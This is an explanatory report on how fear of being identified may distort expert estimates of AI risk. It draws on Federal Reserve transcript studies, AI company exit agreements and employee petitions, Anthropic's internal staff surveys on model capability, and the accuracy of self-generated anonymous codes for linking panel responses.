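The committee's votes show little disagreement. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences between members' beliefs about the economy and attributes the agreement in votes largely to the chair's power. The economist Ellen Meade read the committee's transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 times whether a member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. She found much more dissent in what members said than in how they voted.

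Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, used records of this kind to test the effect of publication. They found that members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993 on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's stated leaning about its next move.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 is weakened by other changes over the same period. The economy moved through its usual cycle, and the president appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, which might have removed some short remarks. Any of these changes could alter how much disagreement appears in the transcripts.

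### Newcomers and veterans

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with this problem by comparing members with different amounts of experience. A newcomer's reputation is still forming, so she has more to gain or lose from what outsiders read than a veteran of 20 years does. If concern about reputation drives the response to publication, newcomers should change more than veterans who attend the same meetings under the same economic conditions.

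The researchers expected that publication might lead members to prepare more thoroughly, which economists call discipline, or to avoid standing out, which is called conformity. The structure of the meetings helps to separate the two effects. Members spend weeks preparing the views they present in the economic discussion, while in the policy discussion they respond to a proposal that Greenspan has just made. Discipline should therefore show up mostly in the economic discussion and conformity in the policy discussion.

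To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues ran a topic model on 26,645 statements. The model groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a person's speech belongs to each of 40 topics. They then estimated

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\eta E_{it}+\varphi\,T_tE_{it}+\epsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is some measure of member $i$'s speech at meeting $t$, such as how many numbers she mentioned, and $E_{it}$ is her years of experience in the Federal Reserve system. The indicator $T_t$ is 1 from November 1993 onward and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for each member's habits, and $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everybody at one meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient of interest, $\varphi$, measures how the effect of an extra year of experience changed when members learned that their words would become public.

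For numbers in the economic discussion, $\varphi$ was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers rose by $20\times0.21\approx4$ more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a difference of about half the earlier average. The table gives the same comparison for other measures, as a percentage of each measure's average before November 1993. It covers the 19 people who were members at the time of the change, over the eight years from 1989 to 1997.

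| Extra change among newcomers | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | +5.6%* |
| Statements made | −6.4%* | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3.3%* | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −4.7%* | +8.9% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −7.0% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | – | +3.5% |

(Effects with an asterisk are not significant at the 5% level. The similarity figures come from one of three measures the researchers tried. The other two showed almost no effect in the policy discussion.)

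In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept closer to the topics others raised.

A newcomer's probability of dissenting fell by about a fifth relative to a veteran's. The effect looks tiny when expressed as 3.5% because members agreed with Greenspan most of the time. That 3.5% amounts to about three percentage points, which implies that before the change the average probability of agreement was about 86% and that of dissent about 14%.

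### How firm the evidence is

The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions and statements. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of dissent from the topics that members discussed, based on which topics went with disagreement in Meade's records. By this measure newcomers seemed to dissent less, but the effect lost significance when the analysis used 70 topics instead of 40. When they used Meade's dissent records directly, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the effect was not significant.

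The committee as a whole did not become more agreeable by this measure either. The estimated probability of not dissenting was 1.3% lower after 1993, a difference well within what chance could produce. Meade and Stasavage found a general decline in dissent, so the two analyses agree more closely on the direction of change among newcomers than on the average change across the committee.

One check casts some doubt on the finding that newcomers prepared more. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened, so any effect they found couldn't be due to publication. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion still rose by an extra 47.5%, compared with 48% in the real test. This false effect was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to noise. The other signs of extra attention to data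 did not appear in the false test, which supports the researchers' explanation, but the 48% estimate is less certain than it looks.

Greenspan used to visit governors privately before meetings, so they may have settled disagreements with him off the record. When the researchers kept only Greenspan and the regional presidents in the analysis, the main effects grew. The effects also tended to grow when the researchers left out four members who had known about the transcripts before October 1993.

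Hansen and colleagues measured influence to find out whether preparation or conformity mattered more. They counted a member as influential if the topics she raised later came up in other people's remarks, especially those of influential people. Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by an extra 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that preparation probably outweighed conformity. They did not claim that monetary policy improved, and their measure does not show whether influential members were right.

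### From a committee to a survey

The extra preparation resembles the accountability that Lelkes and colleagues think is lost in anonymous surveys. But committee members had never been anonymous. They spoke in front of colleagues and the chairman before and after 1993, and the change only added outside readers. The study is therefore better evidence about the step from confidentiality to publication than about the step from anonymity to confidentiality. Members also heard Greenspan's proposal before they replied, whereas experts usually answer a survey alone.

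Members reacted even though the transcripts would not be public for five years. Holding back individual survey answers for several years might not reassure respondents early in their careers, because they would still be building a reputation when the answers came out.

Panelists also gain experience over the course of a panel. Suppose new researchers keep their estimates close to the field's average until they have some standing, and then report what they believe. Over ten years, the spread of their answers would widen, and an analyst might conclude that the field had become more divided. Comparing these panelists with new recruits at the same career stage would help detect this, but a small panel has few people in either group.

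The Bank of England has tried to encourage preparation while avoiding conformity. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next. In 2015, the Bank committed to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. An expert panel that publishes only summaries could similarly invite members to sign considered statements of their views while keeping their regular estimates confidential.

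### Following the consensus or standing out

Concern for reputation can lead experts to conform or to stand out. In Hansen and colleagues' summary of the theory, experts who are unsure of their own ability tend to follow others, because an error that everyone makes does less harm than an error made alone. Experts who know how good they are may instead take unexpected positions to look clever. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that someone with no idea of her own ability sticks to what everyone already expects, while someone who knows it well may exaggerate her private information to seem confident.

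A simple formula, much cruder than those models, shows what this does to survey answers. Suppose an expert believes $b$, the consensus is $m$, and she chooses the report $r$ that minimizes

$$(r-b)^2+\lambda(r-m)^2.$$

The first part is her discomfort at misstating her belief. The second is the effect on her reputation of being far from the consensus, and $\lambda$ is its strength. Her best report is

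$$r=\frac{b+\lambda m}{1+\lambda}.$$

Her report moves toward the consensus if $\lambda$ is positive and away from it if $\lambda$ is between −1 and 0. An expert who believes 30% when the consensus is 15% reports 25% if $\lambda=0.5$ and 35% if $\lambda=-0.25$.

If the consensus rises to 25% while her own belief stays at 30%, the conformist's report rises from 25% to about 28%, and the exaggerator's falls from 35% to about 32%. Both seem to have changed their minds, though neither has. Candor bias that depends on the consensus cancels out between waves only if the consensus stays the same. When a repeated survey publishes its averages, every respondent can see what the consensus is.

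The conformist's three-point rise may sometimes reflect learning, because colleagues' estimates are evidence and a sensible person may move toward them without thinking of her reputation. To distinguish learning from concern for reputation, an analyst would need to know what she would have said in private.

Comparing average answers with and without names can miss this behavior. If everyone moves toward the average with $\lambda=0.5$, the average stays the same and the standard deviation falls from 20 points to about 13. If estimates followed a normal distribution, a comparison of spreads would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Estimates of AI risk are usually lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones, so a real test would need more people.

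Stock analysts' forecasts provide some evidence that reputation matters. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), as described by Hansen and colleagues, compared analysts who had forecast company earnings for at least three years with those who had less experience. The less experienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as they would if they had more to lose from being wrong alone. They may also have had less information of their own, which is an honest reason to stay close. Because analysts put their names to their forecasts, the comparison shows how the response to reputation varies with experience, but not how much a name changes a forecast.

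Companies also report their earnings within months of a forecast, so everyone can see which analyst was right. An expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe this century will probably never find out how good her estimate was, so her reputation will depend on what colleagues think of the number when they hear it. She is therefore more tempted than an analyst to follow others or to stand out.

### Estimates that can embarrass in either direction

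When students are asked whether they have cheated, only a yes is embarrassing. Few innocent students would falsely confess, so if careful respondents admit to more cheating under anonymity, their answers are probably more accurate. But an estimate of AI risk can be embarrassing whether it is high or low. Someone at an AI company may worry that a high estimate will annoy her employer, while someone at an organization founded to prevent catastrophe may worry about giving a low one.

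If equal numbers of people shade their answers up and down by eight points, an experiment that hides names for half the sample would find no effect on the average. The team would have to compare named and anonymous answers separately among company staff and among safety researchers, which takes a larger sample and creates smaller cells.

In *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson tested whether anonymity and privacy were enough to get truthful answers about sexuality. Even under very private conditions, respondents substantially underreported both LGBT identity and hostility toward gay people. In Ong and Weiss's study, 26% of cheaters denied cheating under anonymity, which is further evidence that removing names doesn't remove all of the bias. Respondents may doubt the promise of anonymity, or they may not want to admit something even to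 themselves.

A student also knows whether she cheated, while an expert may have no settled probability in mind until someone asks for one. Experts' answers may therefore depend as much on how carefully they think about the question as on their fear of being recognized, and anonymity could make them both more candid and more careless. If an anonymous group averaged 25% and a similar group that gave names averaged 20%, the difference would show that names matter, but not which average was closer to what people believed.

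## AI company staff: exit contracts, open letters and internal surveys

People who work at AI companies know the technology from the inside, but they can risk more than most experts by answering frankly. They were less likely than other invitees to join the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, although fear of being recognized is only one possible reason. What they could lose depends on their contracts, the law and how their employers treat dissent.

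### What departing OpenAI staff had to sign

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

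Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where it had made the same promise to them. They still could not disclose its confidential information. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements contained promises not to criticize the company, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

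For someone bound by a contract like OpenAI's, writing a survey comment is riskier than giving a probability estimate. Even a true comment that the company neglects safety could have broken OpenAI's agreement, while an estimate of 30% probably would not have, since it is not a criticism of anyone in particular.

The sums are large enough that even a small risk of being identified matters. Suppose an employee has $1 million in vested equity and would lose all of it if her employer traced a critical comment to her. A 1 in 500 chance of being traced gives her an expected loss of $2,000, as much as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays for a full year of surveys.

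Exit agreements also make it less reliable to look for candor bias by comparing what people report before and after they leave a company. A researcher who signed a promise like OpenAI's may be just as cautious a year after leaving as she was as an employee, so an answer of 12% both times would not show that her employer had no influence on it. An analyst would need to know which former employees are still bound, and under the original OpenAI agreement those employees could not have disclosed that they were.

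### Thirteen signatures in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). All six unnamed signers were among those 11, and nobody who still worked at OpenAI signed by name.

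The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. According to Engadget, they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous system for alerting regulators and the public, to allow open criticism, and to stop using agreements that prevent it. They also argued that existing whistleblower laws were too narrow because the laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

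### Whom whistleblower law protects

California has since met some of these requests with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. These companies may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting certain dangers, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest of these companies must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

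The protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most engineers and salespeople do not qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

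SB 53 would not cover an answer to an outside survey, even if the respondent led her company's safety team, because a survey team is not on the law's list of recipients. It would also be hard to present an estimate such as "20% by 2100" as information about a specific danger at one company. A comment that her employer had hidden a failed safety test might qualify as such information, but the survey team would still not be a listed recipient.

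Other laws don't fill the gap. California has long protected all employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency, but an employee who only believes that AI is dangerous has no violation to report. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered its AI Act since August 2026, but they too are limited to breaches. In Britain, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, which can concern a danger to health or safety. But the disclosure must contain information, and an opinion about the future of AI is unlikely to be enough.

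California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and courts have read that rule broadly. Signing a public petition to the government may therefore be better protected by law than giving the same opinion confidentially to a survey team.

### More than 1,100 signatures in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published a petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automated AI research could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

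There were 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day there were 1,224, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later quoted a count of 1,324. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

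People could sign without appearing by name. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list that a GitHub user posted on launch day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The list gives only an employer for each anonymous signer. It is unclear whether or how the organizers checked that people worked where they said. If they did check, somebody probably learned who the unnamed signers were, which would make those signatures confidential rather than anonymous.

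The list did not protect everyone equally. An unnamed signer at Google is one of a huge staff, but the list also shows an unnamed signer at each of two small startups, Imbue and humans&, where a manager trying to identify the signer would have few people to consider. A few signers counted as named gave only a first name or a pseudonym. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said that he had signed with his real name and that the organizers preferred the pseudonym.

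The table shows how many signers at each of the four main companies withheld their names, based on a count of the copied list. The last column comes from the researcher Andrew Trask (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), who divided a slightly later count of signers by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Unnamed (approximate) | Signers as a share of staff (rough) |
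|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | – |
| All companies | 1,134 | 24% | – |

(Trask used the staff of Google DeepMind for the Google row, but some signers work elsewhere in Google, so 1.9% is too high for DeepMind alone.)

These figures are about the closest anyone has come to observing how the option to withhold names affects participation in this community. If the organizers had required names and everyone who withheld theirs had not signed, the letter would have had 867 signers. The option therefore raised the total by at most 31%, and probably by less, because some of those people would have signed anyway. Nobody knows how many other employees wanted to sign but did not trust the promise to hide their names.

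A larger share of signers withheld their names at Google than at the other companies, and the gap is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that Google did not endorse the letter. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* quotes a Google statement about developing AI safely that takes no position on the request. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said the world would at some point need to pace AI development. But endorsement can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter of Anthropic's signers also withheld their names, even though their chief executive had signed. Some may have worried about online abuse from strangers or about how future employers would react.

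### Whether speaking has become safer

The comparison with 2024 seems encouraging. No one then working at OpenAI signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name, while about 270 people at OpenAI put their names on the 2026 list. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed by name in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, are also on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees.

But the letters asked for very different things. The 2024 signers accused AI companies of silencing their staff, while the 2026 signers asked the government for something that two of the largest companies also wanted. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So an OpenAI employee who signed it was not defying her employer. She was also one of 330 signers, which makes punishment less likely than it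 would have been for one of the 11 in 2024.

The personal comments on the letter's website are better evidence that speaking is safer. One Google employee wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. An Anthropic manager called the industry's attempt to build systems smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Both comments would have been hard to publish under an agreement like OpenAI's old one. However, only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a public comment, and those who felt most at risk had the least reason to leave one.

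More recent reports point the other way. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London about legally binding limits on what they can say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* probably concerns the same complaint, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence. The complaint came about three months after 191 Google employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff can apparently feel free to sign a general statement and still feel unable to discuss what they see at work.

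In a survey of AI risk, an employee's numerical answer is as general as a petition, but the reasons for it may depend on things the employee has seen and promised not to reveal. If so, even a candid respondent may leave the comment box empty.

### What a signature says about an estimate

The letter can't stand in for a survey, because people with very different estimates could all sign it. It does cover far more company staff than any expert panel: the 27 or so lab employees in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are about 2% of the number who signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much the signers disagree. A Google researcher who signed thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and wants a plan ready in case someone attempts it. A Meta data scientist thinks good outcomes are the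 most likely but takes the chance of catastrophe seriously. An OpenAI researcher is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its wording went about as far as it could without losing signers, and that the word "stop" would have lost many. He also defends the vague phrase "emerging risks", which could mean hacking by today's models or the end of humanity. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose staff gave the highest estimates in Bensinger's survey, called the letter "a far cry from real candor". He assumed that company communications teams had fought over the phrasing.

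The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk*, which many AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023, was blunter. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Its introduction said that it could be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement aimed to overcome this. The 2026 petition does not mention extinction, but the two texts had different purposes and the second had to appeal to a government, so the omission doesn't show that company staff became less worried.

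No one can infer much from the people who did not sign, either. By Trask's count, about 96% of staff at the three largest signing companies had not signed by the evening of launch day. Some disagreed, some were afraid, and many had probably not read the letter.

### Pressures in both directions

Company staff may understate the risk because their income depends on the product, their colleagues are building it, and people may ask why they stay if they give a high estimate. Employees who hold equity also gain if investors and regulators think the technology is safe.

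Staff may also have reason to overstate the risk, since a very low estimate could be awkward at a company whose leaders often warn about AI. Critics accuse staff of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful or to bring in rules that hurt smaller competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, rejects these accusations and says every signer he knows is sincere. Even if he is right, an employee who is truly alarmed may lower her estimate to avoid seeming to promote her company.

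Staff of safety organizations face similarly mixed pressures. A researcher who comes to believe the risk is 1% may seem complacent, while one who believes it is 90% may fear that policymakers will dismiss her as an alarmist. Soares's criticism of the petition shows that sounding too moderate can also draw criticism.

These pressures can distort comparisons between groups as well as averages. Suppose company staff believe the risk is 20% and report 15%, while safety researchers believe it is 30% and report 35%. The reported gap of 20 points is twice the real one. If the safety researchers instead fear seeming alarmist and report 25%, the reported gap is 10 points, which is correct even though both groups' answers are 5 points too low. Since nobody knows which pressure is stronger in either group, an analyst can't correct for them just by adding a few points to company staff's answers.

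### Surveys inside Anthropic

AI companies also survey their own staff, and these surveys can influence decisions. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Several cards report employees' answers when asked whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. The employees were judging ability rather than estimating risk, but their answers mattered for safety because, under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work would have triggered further safety requirements.

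| Model and date of card | Staff asked | Question | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 | Could it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Could it completely automate an entry-level research or engineering job? | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools? | 0, after follow-up |
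| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Is it already such a replacement? | 1 |

For Mythos Preview, four people also saw a 50% chance that it would qualify after three months of work on the tools around it.

Anthropic reached the Opus 4.6 result after going back to some respondents whose first answers had pointed toward yes. According to the card, they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic also expected such judgments to become more ambiguous. In the Mythos Preview card, it wrote that the numbers would probably have fallen again after a clarifying conversation, but it had not held one this time.

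Clarifying a misunderstood question is reasonable, but following up only with people who said yes can lower the count and never raise it. Suppose that 3 of 16 employees believe a model qualifies, and that each of the 16 has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, five say yes at first. If the follow-ups correct every mistaken yes but no mistaken noes, the final count averages 2.4, below the 3 who believe the model qualifies.

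That bias is small, but pressure could make it much larger. If half of the people who sincerely said yes changed their answers when a colleague asked them to explain, the count would fall to 1.2. The card gives no indication that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out, because the people asking and answering worked for the same company and the result affected a product release. Asking a random sample of respondents to reconsider, whatever their answers, would have distinguished confusion from pressure somewhat better.

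The follow-up also implies that Anthropic knew who had given which answer, so at least that survey was not anonymous. When the published result is that all 16 people ended up answering no, anyone who knows that a colleague took part also knows her answer. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic drew respondents mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, which gives colleagues a short list of candidates. The Opus 4.6 card also reports that respondents' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Publishing that range carries the same risk as publishing the one from the 2020 survey.

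Even if everyone answers candidly, surveys of groups this small can miss a lot of disagreement. If the 16 were a random sample of a large staff, as many as 17% of that staff could have answered yes, and a sample with no yes answers would still occur about 5% of the time. They were not a random sample, and heavy users may judge a model more accurately than other staff or may be unusually enthusiastic about it.

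Anthropic published totals for each model but no records linking a person's answers across surveys, so readers can't tell whether the person who said yes about Mythos Preview had said no about Opus 4.6 or had not taken part. The question also changed between system cards, so even linked answers would not show whether someone had changed their mind or was responding to the new wording. Anthropic could easily run a linked survey internally because it already knows who its respondents are, but it would be much harder to establish whether they would then answer candidly.

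### No direct measurement

To measure candor bias in estimates of AI risk, researchers would have to ask similar experts the same question under randomly assigned promises of privacy. No published experiment seems to have done this, with company staff or anyone else. The studies of students and Federal Reserve officials did not involve estimates of AI risk, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* chose whether to give their names.

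The size and direction of the bias are therefore unmeasured. If company staff report an average of 15%, the true average could be 25% or 10%, or the reported figure could be accurate.

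## Codes that respondents make up themselves

A panel survey can link each person's answers across waves without storing names. In each wave, respondents answer a few questions about facts that don't change, such as their mother's first name, and the answers form a code. If a respondent gives the same answers every time, the team can use the code to find her earlier record. Researchers have used these self-generated codes to ask teenagers about drugs and soldiers about their mental health. No one seems to have tested them on AI experts, who are fewer and much easier to look up.

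### From four questions to a linked record

In *An investigation of psychological responses to COVID-19 in Irish healthcare workers*, a study of hospital staff, respondents make a code from the first letter of their mother's first name, their number of older brothers, their month of birth and the first letter of their own middle name. Someone with a mother named Ruth, one older brother, a birthday in May and the middle name Anne would write R-1-05-A.

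With exact matching, the team links two records if they have the same code and nobody else in either wave has it. One slip breaks the link. If in the second wave the respondent counts a stepbrother she left out in the first, she writes R-2-05-A, and the team counts her as two people, one who dropped out and one who joined.

Many teams therefore also accept codes that differ in one answer. Direnga, Timmermann and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Application of Self-Generated Identification Codes (SGICs) for Matching Longitudinal Data*, describe a simple way to do this. They compare every code from one wave with every code from the other and count the answers that differ. They link two records only if at most one answer differs and each record is closer to the other than to any other record.

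They also say that a good question must apply to everyone, that its answer must never change, and that the respondent must know the answer but the researcher must not. The Irish questions don't fully meet these conditions, since many people have no middle name and, as the stepbrother case shows, families change.

### How many records the codes link

In the best-known test, a seven-question code linked the questionnaires of 92% of American school students after a month and 78% after a year (Kearney, Hopkins et al., 1984, *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data*). Researchers have since tried similar codes on school students in Dublin (Grube, Morgan and Kearney, *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies*), Germany (Lipp, Stadtmüller et al., 2021, *Using Record Linkage to improve matching rates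 of subject-generated ID-codes*) and Hong Kong (Choi, Andres et al., 2025, *Using self-generated identification codes to match anonymous longitudinal data*).

| Study | Time between waves | Exact matches | Exact and near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | 1 month | 67% | 92% |
| Kearney and colleagues | 1 year | 46% | 78% |
| Grube and colleagues | 1 month | 71% | 88% |
| Direnga and colleagues | 3 months | – | 76% |
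| Lipp and colleagues | 1 year | 67% | – |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 year | 49% | 73% |

(The Dublin figures assume that 15% of students were absent. Without that adjustment they are 60% and 75%. In the two German studies, students who missed a wave count as unmatched.)

Simple arithmetic explains why tolerating one error helps so much. If a respondent repeats each of seven answers correctly with probability $p$, the exact and one-error rates are

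$$p^7\quad\text{and}\quad p^7+7p^6(1-p).$$

With $p=0.944$, the formula predicts 67% and 95%, close to what Kearney and colleagues found after a month. With $p=0.895$, it predicts 46% and 84%, and the observed rates after a year were 46% and 78%. The observed one-error rates are slightly lower than predicted, probably because some people make several errors.

Each extra question gives respondents another chance to make a mistake. Lipp and colleagues started with a six-question code, which matched only 51% of cases. Leaving out two problematic questions, eye color and the initial of the child's first primary school teacher, raised the match rate to 67%.

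Direnga and colleagues, who teach engineering in Hamburg, had previously used official student numbers to match 72% of later tests to an earlier one. With self-generated codes, allowing one error, they matched 76%. This doesn't prove that the codes are more reliable, because the two figures come from different years and some students took only one of the tests. Comparing handwriting gave a better check. It suggested that about 237 of 314 handwritten later tests had a matching earlier test, and the codes had already matched 220 of those (93%). Online surveys have no handwriting to compare, and the nearest substitute, the style of people's comments, can also identify them.

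Losses add up over many waves. If each yearly link succeeded independently 78% of the time, only 37% of people who answered all five waves of a panel would have an unbroken record. Searching earlier waves can repair some breaks. In a German crime survey with 13 waves, the team had compared each new wave with only the previous two. It filled 3,589 gaps by searching the earlier waves as well (Beckord, 2023, *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes*).

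### Who goes missing

Soldiers are in some ways a better comparison for AI company staff than schoolchildren are, because soldiers also have an employer with power over them. *The Airman's Edge Project* used self-generated codes because military personnel report fewer suicidal thoughts when someone can link their answers to them.

Wilson, Hoge and colleagues (2010), in *Application of a new method for linking anonymous survey data*, used four self-generated codes and demographic facts to link surveys of American soldiers three, six and twelve months after they returned from Iraq. The soldiers they could link had about the same rate of post-traumatic stress disorder as those they could not, which is reassuring because soldiers might want to hide the disorder. But 4,903 soldiers answered the first survey and 2,544 the last, so the team could have followed at most 52% of the first group throughout.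 *The evolution of mental health outcomes across a combat deployment cycle*, a study of the Guam Army National Guard, used such codes to link only 248 soldiers across all three waves.

Among teenagers, the losses were less evenly spread. In Dublin, 18% of students whose codes matched exactly had ever used drugs, compared with 23% of those who made one error and 29% of those whom Grube and colleagues could not match. Counting only the matched students would have lowered the estimate of lifetime drug use from 22% to 19%. Drug users may have missed more school, which could explain why more of them went unmatched. But absence can't explain the higher drug use among students who made one error, because they were present both times. Kearney and colleagues found few such differences once they excluded absent students.

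In Hong Kong, boys and the youngest students were less likely to have codes that matched exactly. Choi and colleagues could not match 27% of the 1,064 students. The unmatched students skipped more questions and had less favorable views of the sexual health program under evaluation. An expert panel could lose people in the same way. Researchers who think a survey exaggerates AI risk may take less care over their codes or not return at all.

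Zhang and colleagues could compare the people who returned in 2019 with those who did not, because they had a list of names. With codes alone, someone who left the panel looks the same as someone who mistyped a letter of their code. Lipp and colleagues used a simple partial remedy: they asked students whether they had taken part the year before. In the second wave, 9% said yes but had no matching code in the first.

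### Wrong links and false converts

A code can also link the wrong people. McGloin, Holcomb and Main (1996), in *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information*, checked for this with 745 students whose questionnaires also carried anonymous stickers. The codes matched 75.2% of the pairs correctly and 2.7% wrongly, and left 22.1% unmatched. An analyst sees only the pairs that the codes linked, so the error rate that matters is

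$$\frac{2.7}{75.2+2.7}\approx3.5\%.$$

Wrong links lower the measured correlation between waves. If a share $w$ of links is wrong and true answers correlate at $r$, it falls to $(1-w)r$. The variance of individual changes is then

$$1+\frac{wr}{1-r}$$

times as large as it should be. With 3.5% wrong links and a correlation of 0.8, it rises by 14%. With a correlation of 0.6, it rises by only 5%, so wrong links do more damage when people's opinions are stable.

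Missed links matter more than wrong ones when measuring change in the average estimate. If 300 people answer both surveys, their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between surveys is 0.8, the minimum detectable change is 2.0 points with perfect linkage, 2.5 with codes as reliable as these, and 4.6 with no linkage.

Random wrong links among people who answered both waves don't bias the average change. If two of them get each other's second answers, the errors cancel. Linking someone who left to someone who joined can bias the average, because it counts turnover as change. In the earlier example, leavers averaged 10% and newcomers 22.5%. If all the wrong links were of this kind, they would add about 0.4 points to the average change.

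Wrong links distort individual changes much more. If 1,000 linked records have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, and answers follow a normal distribution, about seven records will show a change of more than 40 points, and five or six of those will be wrongly linked. Real estimates of AI risk are skewed, so the exact numbers would differ, but most of the largest apparent changes would still come from comparing two different people.

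Researchers can look for wrong links by comparing exact matches with near matches. In Dublin, the correlation between students' two reports of how much they smoked was 0.81 for exact matches and 0.78 for near ones. About 4% more wrong links among the near matches would cause a drop of that size, but carelessness could also contribute, since students who are careless with the code may also be careless with their answers.

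Asking respondents whether they took part before also helps, but it catches only some mistakes. Lipp and colleagues found matching codes for 0.1% of second-wave students who said they had not taken part before. Their check would miss two returning students whose records had been swapped.

### 300 respondents and 5,000 codes

Different people can also have the same code. With $n$ respondents and $N$ equally likely codes, the expected number of pairs who share one is

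$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2N}.$$

For 300 respondents and 5,000 codes, that is about nine pairs, or up to 18 people whom the team cannot tell apart by code.

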